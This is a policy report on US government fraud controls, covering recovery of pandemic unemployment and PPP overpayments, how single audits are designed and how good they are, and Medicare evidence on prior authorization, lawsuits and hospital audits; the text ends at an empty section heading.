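By April 2024, states had recovered only $3.7 billion, or 6.7 per cent, of the $55.2 billion in overpayments they had identified in the pandemic unemployment programmes up to September 2023. They waived another $11.6 billion, which the law allowed when the claimant was not at fault and recovery would be unfair. Most of the identified overpayments were not classed as fraud.

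In fiscal year 2023 the same states recovered an amount equal to 45.6 per cent of the overpayments they identified in ordinary unemployment insurance, compared with 6.0 per cent in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Labor Department officials gave GAO several explanations for the gap. Some states had built separate computer systems for the pandemic programmes that did not connect properly to their usual recovery process. For some of the programmes, the law gave states only three years to deduct an overpayment from later benefits. Identity theft was also more common, and a state has to find out who the thief is before it can ask for the money back.

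Some states did little to check claims or recover overpayments. *Improper Payments in Pandemic Assistance Programs* (Hatch and Ortiz, 2024) cites an audit which found that 40 per cent of state agencies had not made the required comparisons with employment and income data, and that 38 per cent had not tried to recover overpayments by deducting them from other government payments.

In April 2022 the SBA decided to stop collecting defaulted loans of $100,000 or less, saying that collection would cost more than it raised. The inspector general objected that the agency had not done the analysis to support this, and estimated that the decision affected $1.1 billion in Paycheck Protection Program loans and as much as $62 billion in disaster loans. The SBA reversed the decision in January 2024, after a new study of the Paycheck Protection loans predicted net recoveries of $104 million to $223 million.

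The largest recoveries came from money that banks or borrowers still held. Dodaro reported that banks had returned $8 billion to the disaster loan programme and that investigators had seized more than $1 billion. Borrowers had returned over $20 billion more, though not all of it was related to fraud.

By the end of 2024, according to GAO, the Justice Department had announced fraud-related charges against at least 3,096 defendants across all pandemic programmes. Of those defendants, 2,415 had pleaded guilty and courts had convicted another 117 at trial. Among the 2,143 already sentenced, 81 per cent received prison terms, mostly of between one and five years. The sums recovered or ordered were comparatively small. Forfeitures had brought in more than $1 billion by the end of 2023, and the department had won more than $500 million in civil settlements and judgments by the end of 2024. Courts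 had also ordered hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution, which defendants may not be able to pay.

The penalties were severe, but few people faced them. The owner of a jet charter company, for example, paid $287,055 to settle allegations that he had spent $98,929 of a Paycheck Protection loan on himself. If every cheat settled on those terms, the deterrence condition would require the government to catch about one in three. The SBA and its partners issued more than 15 million loans. Even if only 1 per cent were fraudulent, there would be 150,000 fraudulent loans and only about 2,500 convictions. Some defendants filed dozens of applications, and more cases are coming, but the share caught seems very unlikely to approach one in three.

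### The change of December 2020

In December 2020, Congress required people claiming Pandemic Unemployment Assistance to submit documents showing that they had been employed or self-employed. States had to review these documents and have procedures for verifying identity. We can learn little about what the documents achieved by comparing the nine months of self-attestation before the change with the roughly eight months of documents after it.

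Any fall in fraud in 2021 might be due to checks that states had adopted in 2020, before the new law could have had any effect. In a GAO survey, the share of states verifying government-issued identification rose from 35 per cent in April 2020 to 77 per cent in December, then to 85 per cent by May 2021. GAO asked states which checks they used but did not measure how much fraud got past them, so the survey cannot be used to compare fraud rates before and after the law.

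Some states also applied their new checks only to new claims. One claimant applied in July 2020, a month before the state began verifying identity. The state never went back to verify the claimant's identity and paid more than $13,000 over 65 weeks, even though an unusually high number of claims came from the same single-family address. Some payments in 2021 were therefore for older claims that had not passed the new checks.

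The reward for false claims also rose just as they became harder to make. A federal supplement of $600 a week had ended in July 2020, and Congress restored it at $300 for the weeks after 26 December. Twenty states then left the programme in June and July 2021, which changed the group of claimants again.

It's also unclear how strict the new requirement was in practice. States had few ways to verify the income of gig workers. In one case GAO examined, a state accepted a tax form that used several different fonts and showed someone else's Social Security number. The requirement might have deterred casual cheats but barely slowed anyone willing to edit a form. The before-and-after record is consistent with either a large effect or a very small one.

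### Why pay first at all?

The case for paying quickly in the spring of 2020 was strong. By the third week of April, 26.5 million workers had filed for unemployment benefits. By the end of May, states had received 8 million applications for the new programme alone, from people whose earnings they had never had to verify. The SBA issued the equivalent of 14 years of lending in 14 days, according to Hatch and Ortiz.

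State computer systems were poorly equipped to take on more work. One state's unemployment system ran on a mainframe from the 1970s, and when officials connected the new programme to it, errors delayed some eligible applicants and rejected others. Adding complicated checks to such a system could have produced many more wrongful refusals. Delaying the money would also have defeated much of its purpose. A self-employed worker with no savings needs money for this month's rent, and a loan meant to keep employees on the payroll is of little use after the firm has dismissed them.

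The CARES Act required states to accept self-certification for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general that oversees relief spending, reports that the Labor Department's watchdog questioned this several times. The department's leaders replied that the law required only self-certification, not proof of employment.

However, paying first also hurt honest applicants. When a budget is fixed, paying a false claim can leave a valid one unpaid. Hatch and Ortiz point out that some eligible businesses and individuals got nothing because programmes ran out of funds, some of which had gone to thieves.

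Speed also mattered most for the first payment. Unemployment benefits go out weekly, so a state could have paid a new claimant at once and finished its checks before paying for the second month. Across 40 states, the average benefit was $232 a week, plus the $600 supplement until July 2020. Four weeks of payments with the supplement would have put about $3,300 at risk. Backdating weakened this protection because claimants could also be paid for weeks before they filed. One state rejected a claim about a month after it was filed because the claimant had not completed an identity check, but the state had already paid more than $9,000.

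### Which checks would have been quick?

In 2023, GAO asked states which controls they had used and when. Forty-seven states and the District of Columbia replied. The table shows the share using each control by April and June 2020, and in the month when the most states used it.

| Control | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying government-issued identification | 35% | 58% | 85% |
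| Outside identity verification service | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Matching Social Security numbers | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Shared database of claims in many states | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Checking the internet addresses that claims came from | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analysis to find unusual claims | 44% | 58% | 92% |

States may have applied a control to only some of their claims, and GAO did not verify their answers, so actual coverage was probably lower than reported. Still, about half of the states reported using several of these checks in the programme's first full month, which suggests that the need for speed did not rule them out everywhere.

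Looking for duplicates is probably the most efficient check, because a computer can do it without asking the claimant for anything. In GAO's sample, one email address was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. One offender filed about 250 claims using other people's identities, and another filed in more than 30 states. Family members may honestly share an address or bank account, so it would be better for a state to hold such claims for review than to reject them automatically. It could have paid everyone else in the meantime.

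Comparing names with death records is similarly quick, but it only helps if somebody acts on the result. Within four months of the CARES Act, the IRS had sent 2.2 million relief payments, worth $3.5 billion, to people it knew were dead. At first it argued that the law didn't exclude them.

The SBA missed an equally simple check on its disaster loans. Businesses had to have existed by the end of January 2020, and the government already knew when they had registered for a tax number. According to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, the inspector general found nearly $1.1 billion in loans and grants to applicants who had registered in February or later. Some may have been trading before they registered, and the SBA only partially accepted the recommendation to tighten this check. But a late registration would still have been a good reason to question the applicant before sending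 the money.

Identity checks take longer and demand more of claimants, who may have to upload documents or appear in person. Checking early has the clearest advantage here, because a state that checks identity only after paying may have nobody to pursue. Officials in three of the 14 states that GAO interviewed singled out identity checks as especially helpful. But these checks can't establish that a person qualifies. One claimant passed an identity check but submitted documents showing work in a different state, and collected more than $13,000 before the state suspended the claim.

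No database records whether a self-employed person lost work because of COVID-19, so this central fact was the hardest to verify. States could at least have checked for impossible answers. One state paid a man for 28 weeks after he certified that the pandemic had forced him to close his lawn business in early February 2020, when the state had no reported cases and no restrictions.

In its April 2025 lessons, GAO advises agencies not to rely on self-certification alone and to assume that criminals already have people's identity information. It accepts that applying every check before payment may be difficult in an emergency, but says agencies should then check soon afterwards because money becomes harder to recover over time. It also recommends building checks and data access into a programme's design. This affects cost as well as fraud, because matching a claim against a database is cheap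 only if the connection already exists when claims arrive. In April 2020, fewer than half of the states that replied were using the shared claims database for the new programme, although every state had joined the database by 2024.

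## How well do single audits work?

The pandemic programmes had to improvise many of the checks they made after releasing money. Congress had already created a permanent check of this kind, the single audit, for federal awards to states, cities, universities and charities in the Single Audit Act of 1984. The Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse* (2025) explains that a single audit reviews the processes an organisation uses to manage all its grants and replaces separate audits of each award.

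### From spending to report

*2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (eCFR, 2026) requires an organisation to have a single audit for any fiscal year in which it spends $1 million or more of federal awards. The threshold was $750,000 until a 2024 revision. It applies to combined spending from all federal sources, so a city that spends $600,000 from each of two agencies needs an audit. A charity whose only federal money is a $100,000 grant to train welders doesn't need one, but it must keep its records available to officials. The rules don't apply to for-profit organisations, and Medicare payments for patient care don't count towards the threshold.

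The organisation arranges its own audit, which creates a conflict of interest. It typically hires a private firm, though a state or local audit agency sometimes does the work, according to GAO's *Single Audits* (2024).

The auditor doesn't test every programme. Suppose a city spends $20 million of federal money in a year: $9 million on transport, $6 million on housing, $4 million on school meals, $700,000 on job training and the rest on a few very small programmes. The auditor chooses which to test in four steps:

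1. She identifies the large programmes. For a city of this size, those are the ones above $1 million, so transport, housing and school meals qualify.
2. She decides which large programmes are low-risk. An auditor must have tested the programme in at least one of the last two years, and the latest audit must not have found serious problems. Say housing and school meals pass, but transport had a serious weakness last year.
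3. She looks for high-risk programmes among the smaller ones, ignoring any of $250,000 or less. She judges job training to be high-risk because it is new.
4. She tests transport and job training. Together they make up 48.5 per cent of the city's federal spending, which exceeds the required 40 per cent. If they had fallen short, she would have had to add another programme.

The auditor normally does no testing on the other $10.3 million that year. A city with a clean record for two years needs only 20 per cent coverage. A large programme can go untested for at most two years in a row, so a finance director can often predict when it will be tested and could prepare just for that year.

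The auditor's report gives an opinion on the city's accounts and on whether the city followed the rules of each programme tested. It also lists findings, including serious weaknesses in the city's controls, major breaches of the rules and known or likely fraud. The auditor must generally report *questioned costs*, meaning spending that may not have been allowable, if they exceed $25,000 for one type of requirement in a tested programme.

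The city adds a plan to correct each finding and an account of what it has done about earlier ones. A senior official signs a statement that all the information is accurate and complete. Part of this late check is therefore also self-reported, although the auditor must assess whether the city's account of earlier findings is reasonable.

The city files everything with the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a public database. The agency that made the award must then issue a *management decision* on whether it upholds each finding and what the city has to do, such as repay money. If the city received the money through another body, such as a state, that body makes the decision.

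### How long an answer takes

The report is due 30 days after the organisation receives it from the auditor or nine months after the fiscal year ends, whichever comes first. The agency then has six months after the clearinghouse accepts the report to issue its decision. The filing deadline for most bodies in California is 31 March, according to the California State Controller's Office's *Reporting Package Due Date*. That date corresponds to a fiscal year ending in June. The table shows the timeline for a dollar that a city misspends on the first day of such a fiscal year, assuming that everyone uses all the time allowed and the clearinghouse accepts the report the day it arrives.

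| Date | Event | Months since the misspending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The city misspends the dollar | 0 |
| 30 June 2026 | The fiscal year ends | 12 |
| 31 March 2027 | The audit report is due | 21 |
| 30 September 2027 | The agency's decision is due | 27 |
| 31 March 2029 | The city may drop the finding if the agency has done nothing | 45 |

If a dollar were misspent on the last day of the year, the audit report would come nine months later and a decision six months after that. For spending spread evenly over the year, the average wait is about 15 months for the report and 21 for the decision. Waits are shorter if the auditor finishes early and longer if there is an extension. The rules also let a few bodies have an audit every two years, which makes the longest waits 33 months for the report and 39 for the decision.

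By the time the report is due, the city is three-quarters of the way through the next fiscal year, perhaps with the same weak controls. By the agency's deadline to decide on the findings, the city is in a third year. Recipients are required to start correcting problems as soon as they receive the report, so a conscientious city need not wait for the agency's decision.

The last row of the table comes from a rule that lets a recipient treat a finding as closed if two years have passed since it filed the report and the agency has issued no decision and is not following up. An agency can therefore lose a valid finding by ignoring it. This is a realistic risk. Thompson Grants' *Sneak Preview* reports that GAO found the Interior Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not consistently issue decisions on grants to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands.

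### Can agencies rely on the audits?

The last government-wide study of audit quality is the *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007), by the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a group of federal inspectors general. The council randomly sampled 208 of the 38,523 audits that the clearinghouse accepted between April 2003 and March 2004. It sampled large and smaller audits separately, taking 96 of the 852 that covered at least $50 million of federal spending and 112 of the other 37,671. Reviewers from federal agencies and state audit offices then examined each auditor's working papers on federal programmes.

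| Audits | Acceptable | Of limited reliability | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ($50 million or more) | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| All others | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| All single audits | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

These are estimates for all audits filed that year, with margins of error of about five to eight percentage points.

Of the 63 audits rated unacceptable, 54 had files that did not support the auditor's opinion on at least one major programme. The other nine had serious reporting errors. In eight of those, the auditor had, apparently through carelessness, given an opinion on a programme that nobody had audited as a major programme.

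Some auditors told the reviewers that they had done the missing work but not written it down, so the ratings may overstate the share who failed to do it. But auditing standards require a record, and without one nobody else can tell whether the opinion is sound. An unacceptable rating means that an agency can't use the audit to determine whether the recipient misspent anything, not that the recipient did so.

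The results look better when measured in dollars. Acceptable audits covered 92.9 per cent of the federal money in the sample. That figure depends almost entirely on the large audits, which the council sampled much more heavily. Large audits covered about five times as much money as all the others combined, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives a rough estimate of 87 per cent. Acceptable audits therefore probably covered most federal money, even though about half of the audits were not acceptable. A smaller organisation tempted to misuse a grant had a close to even chance of getting an acceptable audit.

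Nobody knows whether quality has improved since then. According to GAO, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants reported that 32 per cent of the single audits it reviewed for 2022 failed to meet professional standards in some important respect. The institute's peer review programme used a different test, so we can't use its figure to establish a trend.

The grant regulations used to call for a government-wide review every six years, or at another interval chosen by the White House budget office. By 2024 the budget office had neither started a review nor set another interval. Its staff told GAO that it was a bad time for one because, with new pandemic and infrastructure spending, the results might not represent normal conditions. GAO replied that a review could still produce useful recommendations for future emergencies.

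In December 2024 Congress passed a law that included GAO's proposal for regular reviews. According to the status page for GAO's *Single Audits* (2024), the budget office had no updates in March 2025 on naming an agency to lead the review, and had provided no further information by mid-February 2026.

### What happens to the findings

Even a good audit accomplishes little if nobody acts on its findings. GAO examined $6.97 trillion that recipients spent from direct federal awards between 2017 and 2021, and linked $1.17 trillion of it, about 17 per cent, to severe and persistent findings. A finding was severe if it involved a *material weakness*, the most serious kind of control problem, or if it contributed to an auditor giving a negative or qualified opinion on compliance or being unable to give one. It was persistent if the two previous audits had also reported it.

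The $1.17 trillion is the total spending linked to repeated severe audit findings, not an estimate of losses. If a state spends $2 billion on a programme and its auditor repeatedly finds a severe weakness in how it reports the spending, the total includes the whole $2 billion, even if every dollar went to the right place. GAO warns that this link alone does not indicate fraud, improper payments or even questioned costs.

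GAO identified 213 findings that auditors had first reported in 2015 or earlier and that recipients still had not resolved in 2021. One recipient had broken the rules of two federal awards in 2015. Six years later the problem remained and the auditor's opinion had worsened, but the recipient was still receiving money from both programmes, including extra pandemic relief through one.

The government has no improper payment estimate for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a welfare programme, so single audits are one of the few sources of information about how states manage it. GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2025) counted 162 audit findings across 37 states, including 56 material weaknesses. Of the 162 findings, 105 were the same as or similar to findings from earlier years, and three had been open for more than a decade. HHS had a backlog of overdue management decisions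 and lacked adequate procedures for penalising states promptly. It agreed to work on the backlog but only partly agreed with GAO's recommendation on penalties.

Some organisations may escape the process entirely by not filing a report. The clearinghouse has no list of who should have filed. Each agency knows its own awards, but none of the five GAO examined could identify a recipient that crossed the threshold only when its awards from several agencies were combined. GAO found two organisations that had posted audits on other websites but had not filed them with the clearinghouse, and it couldn't determine how many others were missing. By February 2026, the budget office had reported no progress on this problem either.

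Agencies do not always track even the recipients they know about. GAO's *Single Audits*, a separate report on pandemic relief for tribal governments and organisations, lists 1,849 cases over three fiscal years in which the Treasury might have tracked a recipient's single audit report. In 731 of them, about 40 per cent, GAO found no tracking.

A check made after one grant has been paid out could also inform the decision on the next. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal guidance advises agencies to make sure that a recipient has completed its corrective actions before giving it more money. The regulation itself is less strict. It requires agencies to ensure that recipients act promptly and to track their own use of single audits in award decisions, but it doesn't ban new awards while findings remain open. A grants officer who wanted to withhold new awards until corrective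 actions were complete would also have trouble using the clearinghouse, because its search results don't show whether recipients have carried out their plans.

### Money passed to someone else

States and other recipients often pass federal money on to smaller bodies, known as subrecipients. The federal agency has no direct legal relationship with subrecipients, so it relies on the first recipient to check them. GAO's *Grants Management* (2025) analysed 3,680 findings from 2022 to 2024 about recipients that passed money on. Software grouped the findings by their wording, and 1,332 (36 per cent) fell mainly into three groups relevant to overseeing subrecipients.

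The largest group, with 517 findings, involved failures to report these smaller awards to a public database. One auditor tested 96 awards and found that the recipient had failed to report more than half of them, worth over $130 million. Another 482 findings mostly involved failures to monitor subrecipients, such as not assessing their risk or reading their audit reports. The remaining 333 concerned eligibility, including failures to check whether the government had barred a subrecipient from receiving federal money.

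This last check is made before payment and takes only a search of a federal list. An auditor who reports that a recipient skipped it can't undo the payment, but she can get the recipient to search the list before making the next one. A check after payment can therefore make checks before payment more reliable, even if it recovers no money.

Auditors attributed at least 524 of the 1,332 findings to inadequate controls and at least 172 to recipients not knowing or understanding the rules. Others resulted from mistakes, missing records or a shortage of staff. Dishonesty is not among the main causes that GAO reports. The analysis shows which problems are common among findings, but not what proportion of all recipients have them.

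### Judging the audit by its purpose

The single audit was not designed to catch individual false claims. If a large university lied to get a $100,000 training grant, its auditor might not test that programme for years, or might test it without picking the relevant payments. The council's 2007 study found that neither the law nor auditing standards set a minimum number of transactions to test, and that auditors were inconsistent in how many they chose.

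Congress wanted single audits to improve financial management and reduce overlapping audits. Under the eCFR, an agency that wants more audit work must first use what the single audit provides, and must arrange funding for the extra work. After the 2007 study, GAO's testimony to Congress, *Single Audit Quality*, supported the single audit as a key way to hold grant recipients accountable, but described audit quality as a longstanding concern.

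Some evidence suggests that recipients fix the problems auditors report. Of the 44,104 findings that GAO examined from 2017 to 2021, only 7,071, or 16 per cent, were in at least their third consecutive year, as one would expect if recipients usually correct problems within two years. But some of the other findings may have been too new to count as persistent, and a poor audit might miss a problem that still exists. Overall, single audits seem reasonably useful for finding weak controls in large organisations and much less dependable for smaller ones. Their most obvious failure is that agencies let serious findings stay open for years.

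It is much less clear whether single audits also deter deliberate misuse. Suppose a recipient misspends $50,000. There is a one-in-two chance that the auditor tests the programme, a one-in-ten chance that her sample then includes the payment, and a one-in-two chance that she does the work properly. The chance of discovery is therefore one in 40. Under the deterrence condition, repayment and penalties together would have to cost the recipient $2 million. Losing all future grants might cost that much, but the threat is weak if agencies keep funding recipients with old, serious findings.

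The number of findings can't show whether the single audit deters misspending, because it might rise when recipients behave worse or when auditors do better work. Researchers have measured deterrence in hospital audits, and the recent change in the single audit threshold could allow a similar test. Organisations that spend between $750,000 and $1 million no longer need an audit, while those just above $1 million still do. Inspectors general could use the same methods to audit random samples of both groups, covering years before and after the change. If misspending rose only among the exempt organisations, the single audit had probably been preventing some of it.

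That comparison would not show whether audits worked by frightening people or by correcting weak controls, but a randomised trial could. At the start of a fiscal year, the government could tell a random half of a group of recipients that their auditors would test a programme not due for testing. A separate team could then check that year's spending in both halves. If the warned recipients misspent less, it would be because they expected an audit, since no auditor would yet have corrected anything.

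## Do prior approval, later audits or lawsuits stop more false Medicare claims?

Medicare has tried prior approval, later audits and lawsuits, and its billing records let researchers measure how hospitals and ambulance companies responded. One study follows ambulance companies, which the government first pursued in court and later required to get prior authorization. Another follows hospitals, whose bills private contractors audited after Medicare had paid.

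In both cases, the claim in doubt is that a patient needed the service. Some of these claims are lies, while others are honest misjudgements, such as when a hospital admits someone overnight who would have been fine at home.

### Ambulances used as taxis

People whose kidneys have failed typically have dialysis, a treatment that cleans their blood, three times a week. Many arrange their own transport. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient can't travel safely any other way, for example because he is bedridden. In 2010 it paid a base rate of about $210 a ride. Regular passengers took about 20 one-way rides a month, so each could bring an ambulance company more than $4,000 a month.

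Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) found in *Ambulance Taxis* that Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency rides to and from dialysis between 2003 and 2017. Rides more than tripled from 2003 to 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure rose by only 54 per cent. Prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride and manipulating records to justify the rides. The evidence in one case included video of supposedly bedridden patients walking.

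Until late 2014, a company drove the patient, billed Medicare and showed evidence of need only if Medicare asked. On 15 December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, where such rides were especially common. In January 2016 it added Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and Washington, DC. A company now had to get approval for each regular passenger and renew it periodically.

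Medicare introduced the rule in stages, so the researchers could compare how payments changed in districts during the two years after the rule arrived with how they changed over the same months in districts without it. A nationwide change, such as a new payment rate, would affect both groups and so cancel out.

Medicare's payments for these rides fell by 67.7 per cent, and the fall was immediate and lasting. The paper's summary gives 68 per cent as the fall in rides, but its detailed estimate works out at about 60 per cent. The margins of error are wide, roughly 36 to 84 per cent for payments and 43 to 72 per cent for rides, but even the smallest falls in those ranges are large.

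Payments fell by 70 per cent in the first three states and by about 66 per cent in the states that Medicare added in 2016. The added states had started from more ordinary levels, which makes it less likely that rides in the first three fell only because there had been so many. A separate federally funded evaluation, which Eliason and colleagues cite, also found that the rule reduced spending.

Part of the fall came from refusals. Medicare turned down 65 per cent of approval requests in the first year. It also denied 22.7 per cent of the bills it received in January 2015, up from 5.7 per cent in the year before the rule. Denials then declined, which suggests that companies stopped requesting approval for passengers who would not qualify. About a quarter of the companies offering these rides left the market. Among those that left at the start, the share of bills denied had risen from 8.1 to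 52.5 per cent.

### Did patients suffer?

Several findings suggest that rides did not fall because the paperwork discouraged companies from carrying people who really needed an ambulance. The patients who still rode were sicker than earlier riders. A typical rider also used ambulances in three months instead of six, which would be expected if more riders were recovering from a short illness. In an earlier evaluation, companies called the process frustrating, but most denials arose because patients did not meet Medicare's existing conditions.

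The researchers also found no evidence that the rule led patients to miss treatment, go into hospital more often or die. This held both for dialysis patients in general and for those who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the rule. The estimate for missed treatment is precise enough to rule out a fall of even 0.6 per cent in dialysis sessions.

The result for deaths is much less precise. About 1 per cent of dialysis patients died in a given month, and the margin of error runs from about 8 per cent fewer deaths to 15 per cent more. A large rise in deaths would be surprising, since patients attended the same number of sessions, but the death figures alone can't rule it out.

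Eliason and colleagues estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion and avoided 21.2 million rides if it had required prior authorization from 2003. Medicare's chief actuary expected a nationwide programme to cost $38.1 million in its first year and $28.6 million in each later year. The savings estimate assumes that companies in 2003 would have reacted as companies did in 2014. It could also overstate the gain to taxpayers, because some dishonest companies might have billed for something else instead. Medicare finished extending the rule nationwide in August 2022.

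### What the lawsuits achieved

The government had already been taking ambulance companies to court. It could bring criminal charges, which can lead to prison, or sue under the False Claims Act. This civil law makes firms that overbill federal health programmes liable for up to three times the damages. Private individuals with evidence of fraud can file such a suit on the government's behalf for 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Eliason and colleagues found 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over about 25 years that concerned needless ambulance rides to dialysis.

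They then measured what happened in a court district in the two years after its first case of each kind, using the same method as for prior authorization.

| Action | Medicare payments for rides | Number of rides | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Down 68% | Down 60% | Down 25% |
| Criminal case | Down 19% | Down 24% | Down 4%, not statistically significant |
| Civil case | Down 4%, not statistically significant | Up 3%, not statistically significant | Up 1%, not statistically significant |

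Criminal cases also deterred companies that prosecutors had not charged, since only about 15 per cent of the reduction in payments came from those they had. But the effect was modest, and further cases in the same district added little. Districts where government lawyers spent more hours in court did not have fewer rides.

The low odds of being charged or sued explain much of this. The researchers estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Prosecutors charged 28 companies in those years, and 44 faced civil suits, so a dishonest company had a 2.4 per cent chance of being charged and a 3.8 per cent chance of being sued. Under the deterrence condition, even a company that could pay triple damages in full would need to face a one-in-three chance of having to pay them to be deterred.

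Many defendants could not pay in full. In the 27 cases where the researchers could trace the money, the government had recovered about half of what defendants owed, and in 11 of those cases less than a fifth. The average company taken to court had received about $5.4 million from Medicare for these rides, while the average expected financial penalty was about $72,000. If the risk of prison is ignored, fraud was profitable as long as the profit margin exceeded 1.4 per cent.

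Criminal cases probably worked better than civil suits because they could lead to prison. Nearly all the companies that prosecutors indicted shut down, but civil suits had no apparent effect even on the companies being sued.

These results measure the effect of one more lawsuit in a country where fraud was already illegal. They don't show what would happen if the government stopped suing. Medicare also added prior authorization while keeping the existing fraud laws. Without any threat of prosecution, a company might have forged the documents that prior authorization required.

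### Auditing hospitals after payment

Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each admission, based on the diagnosis and treatment but not on how long the patient stays. Short stays can therefore be very profitable. Government advisers suspected that hospitals were admitting patients who did not need to be admitted.

From 2011, Medicare let its *recovery audit contractors*, private firms that find and reclaim wrong payments, look for unnecessary hospital admissions. There were four, each covering its own part of the country. A contractor used software to pick out suspicious bills, then had a nurse or medical coder read the patient's records. If the reviewer decided that the admission was unnecessary, the hospital had to return the payment. It did not have to pay a fine, although the contractor could report suspected fraud. The contractor kept 9 to 12.5 per cent of the money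 it reclaimed after any appeals.

In 2011, 57 per cent of these reviews found nothing wrong, 37 per cent found an overpayment and 6 per cent found that Medicare had paid too little. At the programme's peak, contractors audited about 4 per cent of all admissions. They reclaimed $229 million in 2010 and $3.15 billion in 2012.

What these audits deterred is hard to measure because contractors aimed them at hospitals that looked wasteful. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, therefore compared hospitals on either side of the borders between contractors' territories, since some contractors audited much more than others. In 2011, for example, one Oklahoma hospital had 1.44 per cent of its admissions audited, while hospitals within 100 miles of it in Kansas averaged 5.42 per cent. To exclude differences due to a hospital's own conduct, she predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at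 other hospitals in the same state.

Where the 2011 audit rate was one percentage point higher, hospital admissions were 1.1 per cent lower that year and 1.9 per cent lower by 2012. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6 per cent, while longer stays barely changed. Admissions remained lower even after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014 and 2015.

Shi estimates that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on monitoring. The range depends on how much of the money reclaimed by contractors Medicare kept, because in 2014 it offered to return part of it to hospitals that dropped their appeals. The table shows her estimates for an average hospital up to 2015, for each extra percentage point of audits in 2011.

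| Estimate | If Medicare returned 68% of the reclaimed money | If Medicare kept all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audits to Medicare | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Reclaimed payments that Medicare kept | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from admissions that hospitals no longer made | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Medicare savings per dollar spent on audits | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings due to deterrence | 89% | 72% |
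| Hospitals' costs per $1,000 that Medicare saved | $218 | $178 |

On either assumption, most of the audits' benefit came from bills that hospitals never sent. Medicare missed this benefit when it assessed the programme because it counted only the payments it had recovered.

Hospitals also spent money on compliance. Their administrative costs rose by about 1.5 per cent in 2011 for each percentage point increase in the audit rate, then returned to normal within about a year. Some of this money probably went on software that checks a patient's record against the insurer's rules to show doctors whether an admission will qualify. Each dollar spent saved roughly $24 to $29 when counting only Medicare's costs, but roughly $4 to $5 when the hospitals' costs are included.

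Two things make the estimates less certain. Admissions fell by an average of 1.5 per cent over the whole period from 2011 to 2015, which is not statistically significant. Shi's estimate of $9.28 billion in total savings nationwide also extrapolates from hospitals near the borders, which she acknowledges requires fairly strong assumptions.

### The patients who arrived after midnight

Shi used a 2013 rule to test whether hospitals were turning away people who needed to stay. Under the rule, contractors could no longer challenge an admission as unnecessary if the patient's time in hospital, counted from arrival at the emergency department, spanned two midnights. Someone who arrived at 11:30 p.m. would pass two midnights after little more than 24 hours, while someone who arrived at 12:30 a.m. would need almost 48. So two similar patients could carry different audit risks because one had arrived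 an hour later.

She compared Medicare patients who reached Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after, both before and after the rule began. Hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the later arrivals. For patients in the middle of the severity range, whose condition was neither clearly minor nor clearly serious, admissions fell by 5 percentage points, or about a quarter.

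These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the group with the largest fall in admissions. Shi concludes that the lost admissions were of low value. That seems reasonable, but the evidence has two limits. The Florida data do not include deaths after discharge, so return visits have to serve as a proxy for health. Hospitals also kept patients for observation, which Medicare does not count as an admission, instead of sending more of them home. The finding therefore suggests that many patients did equally well under observation, but it provides little information about how they would have done at home.

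### Why audits might work on hospitals and not on ambulances

Neither study compares prior authorization with routine audits after payment for the same service. Eliason and colleagues compare prior authorization with lawsuits, and Shi compares more audits with fewer. The claim that audits after payment would have failed with the ambulance companies is an inference, supported by several differences between the two industries.

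The most obvious difference is that hospitals are still operating when they are audited, since they own buildings and expect to bill Medicare for decades. Many ambulance companies were small and hard to detect, and could spend the money and close. Using their estimates of what such companies could pay, Eliason and colleagues calculate that even if a civil suit had been certain, it would have deterred less fraud than prior authorization did.

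The contractors only took back the payment. That can deter a hospital, which has already paid for the nurses and the bed, although it would not normally be enough to deter anyone. If Medicare pays $6,000 for a stay that costs $5,500 to provide, the hospital makes $500. A one-in-ten chance of losing the payment costs it $600 on average, so the admission is no longer worth making. Repayment alone is a weaker threat to an ambulance company, because driving a healthy passenger to dialysis probably costs much less than Medicare pays.

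Hospitals were also making mistakes that they could correct. Their admissions fell over two years, whereas Shi notes that spending drops almost at once when the government cracks down on Medicare fraud. The slower decline would make sense if hospitals needed time to install software and train staff. A company that knowingly bills for ambulance rides for healthy people wouldn't need that time, because it already knows which rides are unnecessary.

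Lawsuits also appear to work better against large institutions. Shi cites a 2023 study by Jetson Leder-Luis, a co-author of the ambulance study, which found that whistleblower suits over fraudulent public spending deterred about $7 of spending for every dollar of settlement. Eliason and colleagues describe his research as being on civil suits against large institutional providers. If so, the False Claims Act may have failed with ambulance companies because they were not large institutions.

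Hospital audits had a higher return than prior authorization, but that doesn't mean they stopped more false claims. On Eliason and colleagues' figures, prior authorization from 2003 would have saved about $11 for each dollar spent on administration, less than half the return on hospital audits. Yet prior authorization eliminated most of the rides, while raising the audit rate by one percentage point reduced admissions by about 2 per cent. Auditors can save a lot on a small budget because they can choose the most suspicious bills, whereas a payer that has to review every regular passenger spends much of its money on people who qualify.

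Prior authorization would also be hard to apply to most hospital admissions. About 73 per cent of Medicare admissions begin in an emergency department, where a patient with chest pain can't wait for a contractor to review the file.

### When the check is wrong

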